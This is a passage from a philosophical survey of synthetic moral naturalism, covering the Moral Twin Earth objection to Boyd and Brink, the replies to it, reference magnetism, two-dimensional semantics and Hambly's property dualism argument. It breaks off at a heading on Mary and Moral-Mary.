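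Brink instead holds that people who use moral words intend to pick out whatever properties are important for justifying characters, actions and institutions to one another. We find these properties by adjusting our general principles and our judgements about particular cases until they fit together, a state Brink calls dialectical equilibrium. Brogaard and Slote argue that this account implies that an act is right if and only if a person whose beliefs had reached this state would believe it is right. They call this anti-realism about moral truth, because it makes truth a matter of what people would believe in ideal circumstances.

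An anonymous reviewer suggested to them that Brink could accept the equivalence without taking it to define moral truth. They doubt that this would rescue his realism, but the suggestion seems better than they allow. Even if a perfectly fair and well-informed jury would convict all and only the guilty, a man's guilt would still consist in what he did, not in the verdict the jury would give. On Brink's account, what people would believe on reflection helps determine which property "right" stands for, but it doesn't follow that an act has the property because of what they would believe. Speakers' intentions also help determine which liquid "water" stands for, and that liquid is H2O whatever anyone thinks.

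In Brogaard and Slote's second objection, Kate and Carl disagree about the death penalty. Kate thinks that every human being has a right to life that nobody can lose. Carl thinks that people who commit extremely cruel acts no longer count as human in the moral sense. Brogaard and Slote argue that the two mean different things by "human", so their argument cannot bring them closer to agreement. In a country where most people agreed with Carl, "wrong" would stand for something different from what it stands for in Kate's, and Brink would be a relativist. But Kate and Carl could avoid the word "human" and ask whether a person who commits such acts can lose the right to life. And on Brink's account, both intend to refer to whatever really does justify treating people in certain ways, so a whole country could be wrong about what that is.

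More generally, Brogaard and Slote hold that no realist can say we learn about right and wrong as scientists learn about the world, because we find out why an act is wrong by reflection, not by experiment. Boyd would reject this contrast because physicists also rely on intuitions. Their intuitions are reliable because they have absorbed a roughly true theory, and Boyd thinks that moral intuitions are trained judgements of the same kind. He can also say that moral reflection draws on observation. For example, a parent who comes to think that she has been too strict has usually noticed something about her child.

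Brogaard and Slote keep the idea that moral words refer to a natural property but reject the idea that we discover what it is by experience. They start from Kripke's view that "red" stands for whatever feature of objects usually causes experiences of red in us, which scientists must then identify. Brogaard and Slote say that when we see one person treat another warmly, we feel warmed ourselves through empathy, and that this feeling is a basic form of approval. On their account, "morally good" stands for whatever it is in people and their actions that causes the feeling. They argue that because empathy consists in taking on what someone else feels, only another person's warmth could cause it, and that we can therefore know a priori that moral goodness is warmth or caring.

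On this account, the identity of goodness with a natural property is both necessary and a priori. The account avoids the question of what experience could count as evidence for the identity, but it is exposed to Moore's open question again. Suppose a man dislikes his elderly neighbour and feels nothing when he thinks of her, but visits her every week because he promised her husband he would. Someone who fully understands "good" can think that these visits are among the best things he does.

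## “Right” on Moral Twin Earth: whether moral words refer as “water” does

If Putnam is right, Oscar's word "water" stood for H2O and his double's word stood for XYZ, because different liquids filled the lakes where each learned to speak. Boyd's theory of moral words has a parallel consequence. If one natural property regulates our use of "right", and a different property regulates the use of a similar word elsewhere, the two words stand for different things. In 1991 Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons described a planet where a different property regulates the use of such a word, and argued that the consequence is false.

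### Two peoples and one practice

Horgan and Timmons grant, for the sake of argument, Boyd's claim that a single property regulates how people on Earth use "right", so that what they say with the word tends over time to become truer of that property. They also suppose that this property is consequentialist, such as producing the most happiness. They then imagine Moral Twin Earth, which has the same geography as Earth and whose people speak a language that sounds just like English. These people use "right" and "wrong" to judge acts, people and institutions, and to reason about one another's well-being. They are normally disposed to do what they call "right", and they usually give such judgements more weight than anything else when they decide what to do. But the property that regulates their word is deontological, meaning that it depends on duties and not only on results. It might be the property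 of following a principle that one could will everyone to follow.

The two peoples agree about many acts, since helping others usually has both properties. But suppose a man promises his dying brother that he will spend the brother's savings on a monument, then gives the money to a hospital, where it does far more good. A visitor from Earth says this was right, and her host on Moral Twin Earth says it was not.

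We could describe their conversation in two ways. Perhaps the words differ in meaning, and each speaker says something true about a different property. Or perhaps the words mean the same, and the two speakers hold different moral theories. Horgan and Timmons think the second description is by far the more natural. If a visitor from Putnam's Twin Earth denies that an Earthling's glass contains water, the two have nothing left to argue about once they know the chemistry. But the two moralists could learn exactly which property regulates each of their words and still go on arguing about the monument.

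The argument against Boyd is then short:

1. If Boyd's theory is true, "right" stands for one property on Earth and for another on Moral Twin Earth.
2. If so, the visitor and her host do not contradict each other.
3. But they do contradict each other, and at most one of them is correct.
4. So Boyd's theory is false.

R. M. Hare had used a similar case in *The Language of Morals* (1952). A missionary arrives among cannibals who have a word for commending people and apply it to those who collect many scalps. We would naturally translate the word as "good" and say that the missionary and the cannibals disagree about which people are good.

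The same problem can arise between two people on Earth. In *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, Horgan and Timmons (1996) quote Putnam on his disagreement with a colleague, Robert Nozick, who thought all government spending on welfare morally impermissible and objected even to public schools. Both men had thought carefully about their views and knew the relevant facts. If further reflection would only have confirmed each in his own view, and different properties regulated their moral words, then on Boyd's account they did not mean the same thing by "wrong". Horgan and Timmons call this kind of result chauvinistic, because it ties a word's meaning too closely to how one person or group happens to use it. Robinson made much the same complaint about Jackson and Pettit's treatment of disputes that reflection would not end.

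### Moore's question asked again

Horgan and Timmons (1992), in *Troubles for new wave moral semantics*, turned the story into a new version of the open question argument. Synthetic naturalists had answered Moore by pointing out that "Is H2O water?" was an open question for Dalton, who simply lacked the information that would have closed it. So the revised question includes the information:

- Given that H2O regulates our use of "water", is this liquid, which is H2O, water?
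- Given that property N regulates our use of "good", is this act, which has N, good?

If "water" works as Putnam thought, anyone who grasps how the word works must answer yes to the first question. On Boyd's theory the second question should be closed in the same way, but it seems as open as Moore's original question. Someone who learns that the happiness an act produces has always guided our use of "good" may still wonder whether we were right to use the word that way.

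Boyd could reply that a person can understand "good" without knowing the correct theory of how it refers, and so may doubt his theory and, with it, the answer to the second question. But the same is true of "water". Most people have never heard of causal theories of reference, yet they do not hesitate over the first question as they do over the second. A naturalist who takes "water" as a model still has to explain this difference.

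Horgan and Timmons first criticized Boyd and Brink, then a proposal by Railton, and in 2009 Jackson and Pettit's moral functionalism. Each time, they imagine two communities that use moral words for the same purposes but differ in the facts that, according to the theory, determine reference. Functionalist theories then face a dilemma. If the definition of "right" contains a complete moral theory, people who would arrive at another theory cannot be disagreeing with us. If it contains only platitudes that everyone accepts, it does not single out one property, a problem that also worried Williamson.

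McPherson points out that the recipe, like Moore's experiment, works on one theory at a time, but the theories seem to fail for the same reason. Two groups who use a word in the same way to deliberate and to criticise one another appear to disagree when they apply it differently, and this shared use is not enough to determine which property the word stands for. If that is right, every realist who wants moral words to stand for properties has a problem, including Robert Adams with his theory about God's commands. David Merli has argued that expressivists face a Moral Twin Earth problem too, although they seem to have an easier time because they take the shared use to be the meaning.

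### Does our judgement count for anything?

The argument so far depends on the judgement that the visitor and her host disagree, which some naturalists reject. *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* (2014), by Michael Rubin, discusses critics who advise realists to accept, whatever their intuitions, that the two speakers do not disagree. This advice is sound only if there are good reasons to distrust those intuitions. In 2013 Jorn Sonderholm tried to debunk them, that is, to explain why people would have them whether or not they were true. Horgan and Timmons replied to him at length in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*. A debunking explanation that helps naturalists like Boyd must not discredit intuitions about distant planets in general, because their account of moral terms is modelled on Putnam's account of "water", which rests on such an intuition.

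Dowell (2014), in *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth*, gives a principled reason for treating Twin Earth and Moral Twin Earth differently. When Putnam asks whether XYZ is water, he asks English speakers to apply a word of their own. When Horgan and Timmons ask whether a word on Moral Twin Earth means the same as ours, they ask English speakers about a language that nobody has ever spoken. Someone can use "elm" competently without being able to tell, from a description of how foreigners use one of their words, whether it means "elm". Dowell argues that if "right" were different, a child who learned the word would also have to learn the skills of a linguist working out an unknown language from scratch. Children learn about sixty thousand words by the end of high school, many of them from hearing the word once, and blind children learn words as fast as sighted ones. They are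 unlikely to pick up so much expertise about translation on the way.

Dowell also describes a theory of meaning on which our sense of disagreement would prove nothing. Ruth Millikan holds that a signal means whatever it must correspond to in order to do the job that keeps it in use. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers take cover, which helps them only when there is danger, so the slap means danger. "Water" likewise refers to H2O because H2O made the word useful to its speakers, however they recognised it. If moral words work this way, their reference is an empirical fact that competent speakers may not know. In that case, when Horgan and Timmons stipulate that the two peoples have been keeping track of different properties, they also stipulate that the two peoples' words differ in reference, and our sense that the speakers disagree is mistaken.

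Dowell claims only that the evidence about language learning favours Millikan's theory and that its critics cannot assume it is false. Horgan and Timmons could accept some of this, since they compare intuitions about meaning to a speaker's sense of which sentences are grammatical, which linguists treat as evidence that other evidence may outweigh. But a sense of grammar concerns the speaker's own language, which is Dowell's point. Her objection does not apply to the revised open question, because it asks English speakers to use the English word "good" and mentions no other speakers.

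### One person instead of two planets

Sinhababu builds on this advantage in *One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases*. You wake up after a crash, and an alien nurse tells you that you come from one of two planets. On both, people have debated morality carefully for thousands of years. On C-Earth, aggregate happiness regulates people's moral concepts, and they agree that it is right to push a man off a bridge if his body will stop a runaway trolley and save five others. On D-Earth, the regulating property is treating people as ends in themselves, and they agree that pushing him is wrong. The nurse asks what you think, and you say it is wrong. She then tells you that your ship came from C-Earth, so the crash must have scrambled your moral judgement. Sinhababu asks whether you would now conclude that it is right to push the man.

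Sinhababu thinks you would not. But if you had said that water is H2O, then learned that your memory was damaged and that XYZ regulated the use of "water" where you came from, you would accept that water is XYZ. If you had picked out the shorter of two men in a photograph as your friend Ben, then learned that you had always called the taller one "Ben", you would accept that correction too. In the bridge story, nobody has to judge whether two people disagree or whether two words mean the same thing. Sinhababu also notes that a follower of Millikan agrees with ordinary intuition that XYZ is not water, so it would be odd for intuition to go wrong only on moral questions.

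A brain injury is an excellent reason to doubt your own verdict, as a naturalist might object, but people on D-Earth, whose brains are intact and who have argued about morality for just as long, agree with you. The forensic team has found out where your ship was built. This seems to have no bearing on whether you may push a man to his death, but on the causal theory it settles the matter.

Sinhababu's second case draws on human history instead of aliens. Prejudices about sex, class and race have influenced moral opinion for much of history, and the values that now oppose them might turn out to be a brief exception. If such prejudices proved to be the strongest influence on the word "right" over all of human history, the causal theory would seem to imply that racism is right. Boyd would answer that these influences distort people's use of the word and so do not determine its reference, as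 he said about the divine right of kings. He thinks that better information tends to correct them. But this is optimistic about the course of history, and Sinhababu asks what we should say if it is wrong. Most of us would say that people had come to believe something terrible, not that racism had become right or had always been right.

Hambly (2024), in *The Intrapersonal Normative Twin Earth Argument*, also drops the comparison of moral verdicts and asks whether a person's own thoughts fit together. He starts from an example of Paul Boghossian's, in which someone moves Peter from Earth to Putnam's Twin Earth without his noticing. Eventually Peter's word "water" stands for XYZ when he talks about his surroundings, but still stands for H2O when he remembers home. Peter thinks "there is water in this lake, and there was water in that one, so there is water in both". On a causal theory, he has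 used two concepts as if they were one, so his reasoning is fallacious, and he could not discover this by reflection.

Hambly's Simon makes the same move, from Earth to a planet where a different property regulates "ought". Suppose Simon decided on Earth that he ought to give a tenth of his income to charity. Years later, on the other planet, he thinks that if he ought to do that, he ought not to buy a boat, and concludes that he ought not to buy the boat. If his earlier decision still uses the Earth concept and the conditional uses the local one, his conclusion does not follow. This is hard to believe, since he has kept one resolution in mind and acted on it.

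Peter's case is awkward too, though, and Boghossian meant it as an objection to a whole family of theories about the content of thoughts. A naturalist who accepts that Peter makes a mistake about lakes can accept that Simon makes one about boats. Simon's mistake is harder to accept, because he relies on the argument to decide what to do. But someone who thinks causal theories are true of "water" has already accepted an awkward consequence of this sort.

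### What people say about "water"

Both the story of the two planets and the revised question compare a moral word with "water", and both rely on everyone judging "water" as Putnam did. Wisdom (2021), in *A dose of reality for moral twin earth*, remarked that nobody had tested this assumption in nearly thirty years of replies. He presented evidence that competent English speakers' intuitions about words for natural kinds are less uniform than the argument requires. In particular, not all speakers treat such words as rigid designators.

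That fits with earlier work on Putnam's own example. In 2017 Tobia, Newman and Knobe reported studies of how people classify things such as a liquid that looks, tastes and quenches thirst exactly like H2O but turns out to be a different compound. People used two sets of criteria, so the liquid could count as water by its colour and taste but not by its deep causal properties. Philosophers had assumed that people used only the deep causal properties.

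These findings weaken both sides' arguments. If ordinary speakers are ambivalent about whether XYZ is water, they may also be unsure whether an Earthling and a Twin Earthling disagree when one calls it "water" and the other denies that it is. People would then often sense a disagreement even when a word's reference may differ between speakers, so that sense would be weaker evidence that "right" has the same reference on both planets. But Boyd borrowed his model from Putnam, who supported it partly with the intuition that the surveys put in doubt. A naturalist cannot reasonably use the surveys to dismiss Horgan and Timmons while keeping the theory of "water" unchanged. The surveys also do not undermine the moral half of the argument, which needs only the judgement that the visitor and her host contradict each other.

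An experiment on moral judgements bears on that half. In 2011 Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues asked people whether, when two individuals reach opposite verdicts on the same act, at least one of them must be mistaken. People mostly agreed when both individuals came from their own culture. They agreed less when one belonged to an isolated tribe with a very different way of life, and less still when one was an extraterrestrial who cared only about increasing the number of pentagons in the universe. Horgan and Timmons can reply that such a creature doesn't share our moral practice, whereas the people of Moral Twin Earth do by stipulation. But the result suggests that the judgement they rely on weakens as the other party becomes stranger, and some of their critics think that Moral Twin Earth is less like Earth than it seems.

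Surveys can show whether philosophers have described ordinary judgements correctly, which matters here because both sides appeal to those judgements. But no survey can show by itself what "water" or "right" stands for. If Millikan is correct, speakers could all agree about what a word stands for and still be mistaken.

### Filling in the story

Stephen Laurence, Eric Margolis and Angus Dawson noticed in 1999 that the parallel with Putnam is inexact. There is no H2O on Twin Earth, so for a strict parallel the property that regulates our word "good" would have to be missing from Moral Twin Earth. If that property were, say, making people happier, nothing on Moral Twin Earth would ever make anyone happier, and the planet would be so alien that we could not trust our intuitions about it. Horgan and Timmons can give up the strict parallel, though, and let both properties exist on both planets,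 as long as a different one regulates the word on each.

Merli asked in 2002 what the two planets would be like if the regulation were as strong as Boyd needs it to be. Presumably each people would arrive at a final moral theory, as we might expect biologists to arrive at a final biology. We would then have objections to deontology that we regarded as decisive, and our twins would have answers that they regarded as decisive. Neither people could get the other to give any weight to its arguments. Merli suggests that we might then start to doubt whether we were discussing the same subject.

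McPherson replies by asking what counts as the end of inquiry. If it is just the point where people stop changing their minds, propaganda could bring it about, yet Soviet biologists who followed Trofim Lysenko's false theories of heredity were still talking about heredity. If instead it is the point people reach by inquiring as they should, the two peoples will probably also disagree about how one should inquire, and we can retell the Moral Twin Earth story about the word "should".

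Väyrynen's *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* offers a related defense of Boyd. Critics tend to overlook Boyd's requirement that, bias aside, what people say with "good" should tend to become truer of goodness over time. Väyrynen argues that if the two peoples' uses of "good" converged as they went on reasoning, and not by accident, the best explanation would be that one property had regulated both all along. Boyd would then agree with Horgan and Timmons that the words have the same reference.

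Suppose instead that the two peoples' views about goodness never converged, even without bias. A realist must say that at most one of the peoples was getting closer to the truth about goodness. Väyrynen argues that some further difference between them would have to explain this. Either "good" does not play the same role in both communities, or one people started with too many false beliefs to learn from, or one reasons by methods that are unreliable on this subject. In each case, he thinks, it is no longer clear that the words have the same reference, and the objection to Boyd needs this to be clear.

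This is the best defence of Boyd's own theory, and it does show that one cannot stipulate different regulating properties and leave everything else unchanged. It is less convincing about the second possibility. Putnam and Nozick may never have agreed, however long they lived, and one of them may have started from false beliefs about property rights or reasoned badly about them. Even so, it is not tempting to say that they were discussing different things. People ordinarily take themselves to disagree about right and wrong without having any opinion on whether they would eventually agree.

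### Disagreeing without contradicting

Another group of replies accepts that the words differ in reference but denies that this prevents disagreement. Suppose one member of a committee says "I am in favour of the plan" and another says "I am not". Both statements are true, since each speaker is talking about himself, but the two still disagree about whether to go ahead. Copp and Merli suggest that the visitor and her host disagree in a similar way about what to do, although each says something true about the property her own word refers to. David Plunkett and Timothy Sundell argue that people can also use a word to dispute how it should be used. Two sports fans who know everything about the racehorse Secretariat may argue about whether he was a great athlete. They may mean different things by "athlete" and still have a real dispute about what the word should mean.

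In *Moral Kombat*, Elliott and Isserow defend analytic naturalism, which they think other philosophers have neglected in discussions of Moral Twin Earth. In their example, Sonya, from Earth, says that giving to charity is obligatory, and Kano, from Outworld, says that it is not. On each planet, moral words refer to whatever best fits the roles that everyday morality there gives them, and these roles differ somewhat between the planets. Horgan and Timmons would say that analytic naturalism makes the dispute merely verbal. Elliott and Isserow reply that whether people disagree depends on their attitudes, not on what their sentences mean.

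They also explain why the dispute seems real. If people on Outworld called an act "right" only when it involved strenuous exercise, we would conclude that they were talking about fitness. We think Sonya and Kano disagree because moral words have much the same place in both their lives. Elliott and Isserow add that analytic naturalists don't have to count every common moral opinion as true. "Obligatory" stands for the property that best fits its role, and some common opinions about that property may be wrong. So two peoples with different moral opinions may be referring to the same property, though Horgan and Timmons stipulate that Sonya and Kano are not.

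These replies probably explain why there seems to be something to argue about. But in a moral disagreement, if one party is right, the other is ordinarily wrong, as Elliott and Isserow themselves say when they introduce a dispute about equality between men and women. Two committee members with opposite preferences can both be telling the truth, and on this account so can Sonya and Kano. Many moral realists adopted naturalism to avoid that conclusion. Väyrynen notes that it is controversial whether real disagreement requires shared reference, and that the intuition behind the Moral Twin Earth objection is more questionable if it does not. But the objection can be made without mentioning disagreement, by asking whether both speakers could be right about the monument. McPherson adds that if the disagreement about what to do consists in conflicting attitudes, the naturalist may have conceded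 an important part of moral thought to the expressivist. Horgan and Timmons (2000), in *Copping out on moral twin earth*, say that Copp's efforts only help to make the difficulty plain. The committee members' disagreement also has no parallel in the story of the astronaut, who has nobody to disagree with about whether to believe that pushing the man is right.

### Properties that are easier to refer to

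To say that at most one of the two speakers is right, a naturalist needs a theory on which both words stand for the same property despite their different histories. On Sayre-McCord's view in *Good on Twin Earth*, we rely on moral theory, not science, to identify what moral words stand for. Our word "good" and our twins' could then stand for the same property even if different natural kinds regulate their use, as long as those kinds belong to one moral kind. McPherson asks what moral theory is. If it is what moral philosophers happen to do, different properties could regulate it in different places. If it is what they do when they reason well, then reasoning well needs a naturalist account too.

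Mark van Roojen (2006) relies on an idea that McPherson calls reference magnetism. Every green thing anyone has seen so far is also "green if first seen before the year 3000, and otherwise blue". Our past use of the word "green" fits both properties equally well, yet nobody thinks the word stands for the second. One explanation is that greenness marks a real division among things, the other property does not, and words tend to stand for properties that do. Such properties attract reference somewhat as a magnet attracts iron.

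Suppose only one such property is close to both the consequentialist property and the deontological one, which is not far-fetched because the two largely coincide. Then "right" stands for that property on both planets, so the visitor and her host contradict each other about the monument, and at least one of them is wrong. Horgan and Timmons said naturalists could not reach this verdict. Billy Dunaway and McPherson defended reference magnetism as an answer to Moral Twin Earth in 2016. They argue that causal theories fail because they give a speaker's surroundings a large part in determining what moral words stand for. Magnets help because real divisions among things are the same on every planet.

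McPherson describes a difficulty that he connects with James Dreier. Suppose our twins have two words. One guides their decisions and criticism as "right" guides ours, but a different property regulates its use. The other applies to just the acts that have the property regulating our word, but nobody there cares whether an act fits it. The first seems the better translation of "right". If so, what a moral word means depends at least partly on what people do with it, and no relation between word and property, causal or magnetic, is enough to fix its meaning.

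It is also unclear what would make a moral property a magnet. If the real divisions are those found in physics, such as differences in mass and charge, neither producing the most happiness nor keeping one's promises is likely to mark one. Biology and psychology have others, and perhaps Boyd's cluster of human goods is among them. But a naturalist who argues this way faces a new form of the revised question. Given that N is the property nearest to our use of "right" that marks a real division among things, are acts that have N right? Someone could accept that N is that property and still wonder why the boundaries that matter to psychologists should settle whether the man ought to have built the monument.

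Ralph Wedgwood tries to connect how people use a word to what it stands for. Anyone who infers "P and Q" from the two sentences separately, and each of them from "P and Q", means "and" by the connecting word, and this use is enough to determine when the whole sentence is true. Wedgwood thinks that "ought" works similarly. Someone who judges that she ought to do something is committed to intending to do it, and the purpose of intentions is to settle on acts that are worth choosing. So "ought" stands for the same thing wherever people use a word in this way, whatever the word's history. If people on some planet do not use their word this way, it does not mean "ought", and any disagreement with them may be merely verbal.

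The proposal gives the right verdict about both kinds of twin. Whether it helps a naturalist depends on what "worth choosing" means. If the phrase is normative, Wedgwood has explained one normative term by another. If the naturalist says that the acts worth choosing are those that produce the most happiness, then a person who intends to keep a promise at some cost to the general happiness has misunderstood the point of intending anything. That is a strong claim to build into the concept of an intention.

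## “What one ought to do is what maximises happiness”: why a true identity would seem open

Suppose naturalists can answer Horgan and Timmons, and being what one ought to do is the same property as maximising happiness. Suppose also that this identity is necessary but can be known only through experience. Many sensible people will still reject it. Nadia, for example, thinks that a sheriff could maximise happiness by framing an innocent man to prevent a riot, but ought not to. If the identity is true, she is wrong, yet she understands the words and has not reasoned carelessly. A naturalist has to explain how this is possible.

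Some naturalists, including Mark Schroeder, point out that people could once doubt that Hesperus was Phosphorus. We can explain their doubt by how they thought of each one. They thought of Hesperus through its place in the evening sky and of Phosphorus through its place in the morning sky, and two different bodies could have filled those places. Philosophers call such a way of thinking of something a mode of presentation. Dalton likewise thought of water as the clear, drinkable liquid in lakes, and a liquid other than H2O could have had those features. To explain Nadia's doubt in the same way, we have to identify the features through which she thinks of what one ought to do.

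### What fixes the reference of “water”

There are two ways to consider a world whose lakes hold XYZ. We can suppose that it is our own world, as we would if chemists announced that the liquid in our lakes had been XYZ all along. We would then say that water is XYZ. Or we can accept that our lakes hold H2O and imagine that they had held XYZ instead. If Putnam is right, there would then have been no water in them. Two-dimensional semantics, a theory of meaning that David Chalmers and others have developed, represents both ways of considering a world. The table shows whether the liquid in some imagined lakes is water, depending on what our own lakes hold.

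| | Imagined lakes hold H2O | Imagined lakes hold XYZ |
|---|---|---|
| **Our lakes hold H2O** | Water | Not water |
| **Our lakes hold XYZ** | Not water | Water |

Each row gives a secondary intension, which is what "water" applies to in every imagined world, given which world is ours. The primary intension runs along the diagonal from top left to bottom right, where the imagined world and our own are the same. Every answer on the diagonal is "water", so people who understand the word can know, without doing chemistry, that water is whatever liquid actually fills our lakes. The identity with H2O is a posteriori because chemists had to discover what that liquid is, but it also rests on an a priori truth about what fixes the word's reference.

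Nuccetelli and Seay, in *Does Analytical Moral Naturalism Rest on a Mistake?*, describe Michael Smith's 2000 argument that synthetic naturalists also need an a priori truth of this kind. Smith grants that we may need experience to learn that rightness is maximising utility. But he argues that anyone defending this claim must rely on a condition that a property has to meet to be rightness, and show that maximising utility meets it. The condition comes either from a stipulation or from reflection on what "right" means, so it is a priori, and we can ask Moore's question about it. Smith concludes that naturalists cannot avoid analysing moral words.

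Nuccetelli and Seay doubt that any analysis in natural terms is correct. They think that when someone compares what she means by "right" with what she means by "maximises pleasure" and finds a difference, she has a kind of self-knowledge, which is normally reliable without investigation. Analytic naturalists would therefore have to explain away her judgement. This seems to put too much trust in introspection, which misled Moore about "ought".

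Richard Yetter Chappell goes further than Smith in a blog post, *Against Synthetic Ethical Naturalism* (2006), arguing that moral words cannot work as "water" does. Suppose that maximising happiness fills the role we associate with "ought" in our world, and that keeping promises fills it in another. On the water model, people in that other world who keep promises at the expense of happiness do not do what they ought. But if that world had turned out to be ours, we would have had to say that they do. Chappell finds this absurd. He thinks that if an act fills the role, it does not matter which world is actual, so the primary and secondary intensions of moral words must coincide.

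He derives a general conclusion:

1. Let X be a complete description of the natural facts of some situation, and A the right act in it. Moral facts supervene on natural facts, so "if X, then A is right" is true in every imagined world.
2. The two intensions of moral words coincide, so this conditional is also true of every world if we suppose that world to be ours.
3. People can know a priori whatever is true on every supposition about which world is ours.
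4. So they can know a priori that if X, then A is right.

Chappell infers that moral realists should be analytic naturalists. That goes beyond the argument, because a truth can be a priori without being true by meaning. Moore thought the basic truths about goodness were of this kind. The claim that the intensions coincide is also a problem for some analytic naturalists. If "good" stands for what we are *actually* disposed to value, as Pigden proposed on Lewis's behalf, then cruelty would be good if we turned out to value it.

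### Pigden's dilemma

Pigden reaches a similar conclusion without using possible worlds. He asks how anyone could prove that goodness is a natural property, and takes heat as his model. People noticed that some things felt hot, that thermometers rose and that ice melted, and they supposed that these effects had a common cause. Some thought the cause was caloric, a subtle and almost weightless fluid. Rumford thought it was a kind of motion, and physicists eventually identified heat with the average kinetic energy of molecules. They could do this because they already thought of heat as the cause of certain effects and could look for what caused them.

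To identify goodness in this way, researchers would need to know some of its effects. If those effects belong to the meaning of "good", then "good" is what Pigden calls an empirical concept, and naturalists already have an analysis of it. That analysis alone would let them believe in moral truths without believing in non-natural facts, which is why they wanted synthetic identities. But if researchers had to discover that good things have these effects, they must have had another way of telling which things were good. The same question arises about that way, and so on until we reach signs of goodness that belong to the word's meaning. Pigden concludes that synthetic identities are redundant if "good" is an empirical concept and that nobody can establish them if it is not. He does not claim to show that they are false, but a true one would be a permanent mystery.

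David Hume, for example, held that the virtues are the traits useful or agreeable to their possessor or to others, and proposed to show this by observing which traits people approve of. Pigden points out that such observations are evidence about virtue only because Hume had first defined a virtue as a trait that gives a spectator a pleasing feeling of approval.

Pigden thinks "good" cannot be a mere label, with no meaning except the property it stands for. Jonah's parents could not have been wrong about which baby was Jonah, because their decision made him Jonah. If "good" were a label, the people who introduced it could not have been wrong about which properties it stood for, but our ancestors surely could have been wrong about what goodness is. Brink suggested that our ancestors used "good" to label something like the property of being what people would approve of after an idealised debate,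 and that they could still have been wrong about which things had that property. Pigden replies that this is a definition of "good" presented as an unlikely piece of history.

This reply works against Brink but less well against Boyd, who does not suppose that anyone ever attached the label. Pigden's regress can also be questioned. People first judged thermometers by whether they agreed with the sense of touch, and later used them to correct it, so no single sign of heat had to be beyond doubt. Sturgeon would say that we can treat our considered moral judgements in the same way, as fallible signs that we correct by comparing them with one another. Pigden admits that real science seldom fits the simple model he uses. But people agreed well enough about which things were hot for the correcting to begin, whereas Nadia and a utilitarian disagree about whether her judgement about the sheriff is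 evidence or an error.

### Hambly's property dualism argument

In 2025 Hambly, in *The Normative Property Dualism Argument*, built a case against synthetic naturalism on doubts like Nadia's. He adapts an argument about the mind that J. J. C. Smart attributed to Max Black in 1959 and that Stephen White has developed. Someone who denies that pain is a certain state of the brain must be thinking of pain through some feature, presumably how it feels, and that feature looks like a second property that brain science has left out. Hambly argues in the same way about normative properties, which include being good and being fitting as well as being what one ought to do:

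1. Assume that every normative property is identical with a natural property, and that these identities are a posteriori.
2. Then being what one ought to do is some natural property, say maximising happiness, and this identity is a posteriori.
3. To explain how someone can rationally disbelieve an a posteriori identity, we must describe a possible world that captures how she takes things to be.
4. Someone can rationally disbelieve that being what one ought to do is maximising happiness.
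5. So there is a possible world that captures how she takes things to be.
6. In that world, the property through which she thinks of what one ought to do and the property through which she thinks of maximising happiness do not go together.
7. She would ascribe the first of these properties either in normative words or in non-normative words.
8. She would not ascribe it in non-normative words, because analytic naturalism is false.
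9. If she would ascribe it in normative words, it brings in a further normative property, which must also be identical with a natural property. We can then ask how someone can doubt that identity, and so on without end.
10. We should reject a theory that leads to such a regress.
11. So we should reject the assumption in step 1.

Hambly calls a belief rational when the believer has good reasons for it available to her. Step 3 requires only a possible world like the one the doubters pictured, not one where Hesperus is not Phosphorus.

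To see why Hambly accepts step 8, suppose that Nadia thinks of what one ought to do as whatever regulates our use of "ought". Given a complete description of the world in non-normative words, she could then work out which acts people ought to do from her grasp of the concept alone. Synthetic naturalists deny that anyone could do this. So suppose instead that she thinks of it as what it is fitting to intend. Being fitting to intend is a normative property, so by the assumption in step 1 it too is some natural property, and Nadia can doubt that identity as well. This starts a regress in which each stage requires Nadia to have another way of thinking about a normative property, and she has a finite mind. The regress in which a true sentence is truly true, and so on for ever, is harmless because it doesn't require this.

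J. L. Dowell and David Sobel offer naturalists a way to resist step 8. Suppose two people agree on a list of acts that ought to be done, but are unsure whether what the acts have in common is maximising happiness or obeying Kant's categorical imperative. If one of them says that what one ought to do is what maximises happiness, she tells the other something about the acts on the list. So the two may be thinking of the property as whatever those acts share. That description contains no normative words, and nobody could derive it from the meaning of "ought". Hambly replies that they needed some other way of thinking of what one ought to do when they drew up the list. His reply is like Pigden's regress, and it seems right about this example.

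Hambly points out that a naturalist can escape either by denying that the identities are a posteriori, or by saying that natural facts fully account for normative facts without normative properties being identical with natural ones. He thinks the second option is more promising.

### Doubt without a further property

A naturalist who wants to keep both the identity and its a posteriori status can say that Nadia uses her two concepts differently. When she judges that the sheriff ought to release the prisoner, she is ready to urge him to do it and to blame him if he doesn't. She can judge that releasing the prisoner would cause a riot and make people less happy without being ready to do anything. Her grasp of the two concepts doesn't require her to pass from one judgement to the other, so she can doubt that they concern the same property. This explains her doubt by the concepts' roles in her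 thinking, without mentioning any further property of what one ought to do.

Ned Block gives an example that supports this answer. A man mistakenly believes that there were two Poles called Paderewski, a politician and a composer. Later he forgets everything that distinguished them and remembers only two famous Poles of the early twentieth century with that name. He can still wonder whether they were one person, although he now associates exactly the same properties with both. Hambly replies that the man acquired the two notions through different properties, and that unless the notions differed in some way, he could not tell which one a new piece of information belonged to. Hambly adds that even if Block is right, we can capture the man's doubt by describing a possible world with two famous Poles called Paderewski.

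This last reply saves step 3 but not step 6, the claim that Nadia's doubt involves two distinct properties. Hambly supports that step with the examples of water and heat, where doubts about the identity of properties do seem to work this way. A naturalist who thinks that "ought" works quite differently from "water" has little reason to accept the step on the basis of those examples. Perhaps "ought" is more like "I". A man with amnesia might know everything written about Jesse Hambly and still not know that he is Jesse Hambly, and he need not think of himself through any special property. Hambly has a good answer to this comparison, taken from Chalmers. If someone knows all the facts but does not know whether he is in Australia or America, an observer who knows the same facts can see where that person is and has nothing left to learn. But an observer who knows every natural fact may be just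 as unsure as Nadia about what the sheriff ought to do. The observer's doubt does not count against the naturalist's claim about the roles of the two concepts, because the observer's concept of "ought" has the same role as Nadia's.

The naturalist can also reject step 3. Before Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem in the 1990s, mathematicians could rationally doubt it, though it is true in every possible world. The doubt was rational because it seemed possible that the theorem was false. Hambly could answer that the theorem is a priori, so mathematicians could in principle rule out the doubt by reasoning, whereas nobody can rule out a doubt about an a posteriori identity that way. White thinks that if no real possibility lies behind a doubt about an identity, the identity must be a priori, but Hambly notes that White gives no argument for this. Hambly calls step 3 only provisionally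 warranted, and challenges naturalists to find another explanation that works. The difference in roles is a candidate, though a naturalist still has to show that a concept with such a role can stand for a natural property.

### Mary and Moral-Mary

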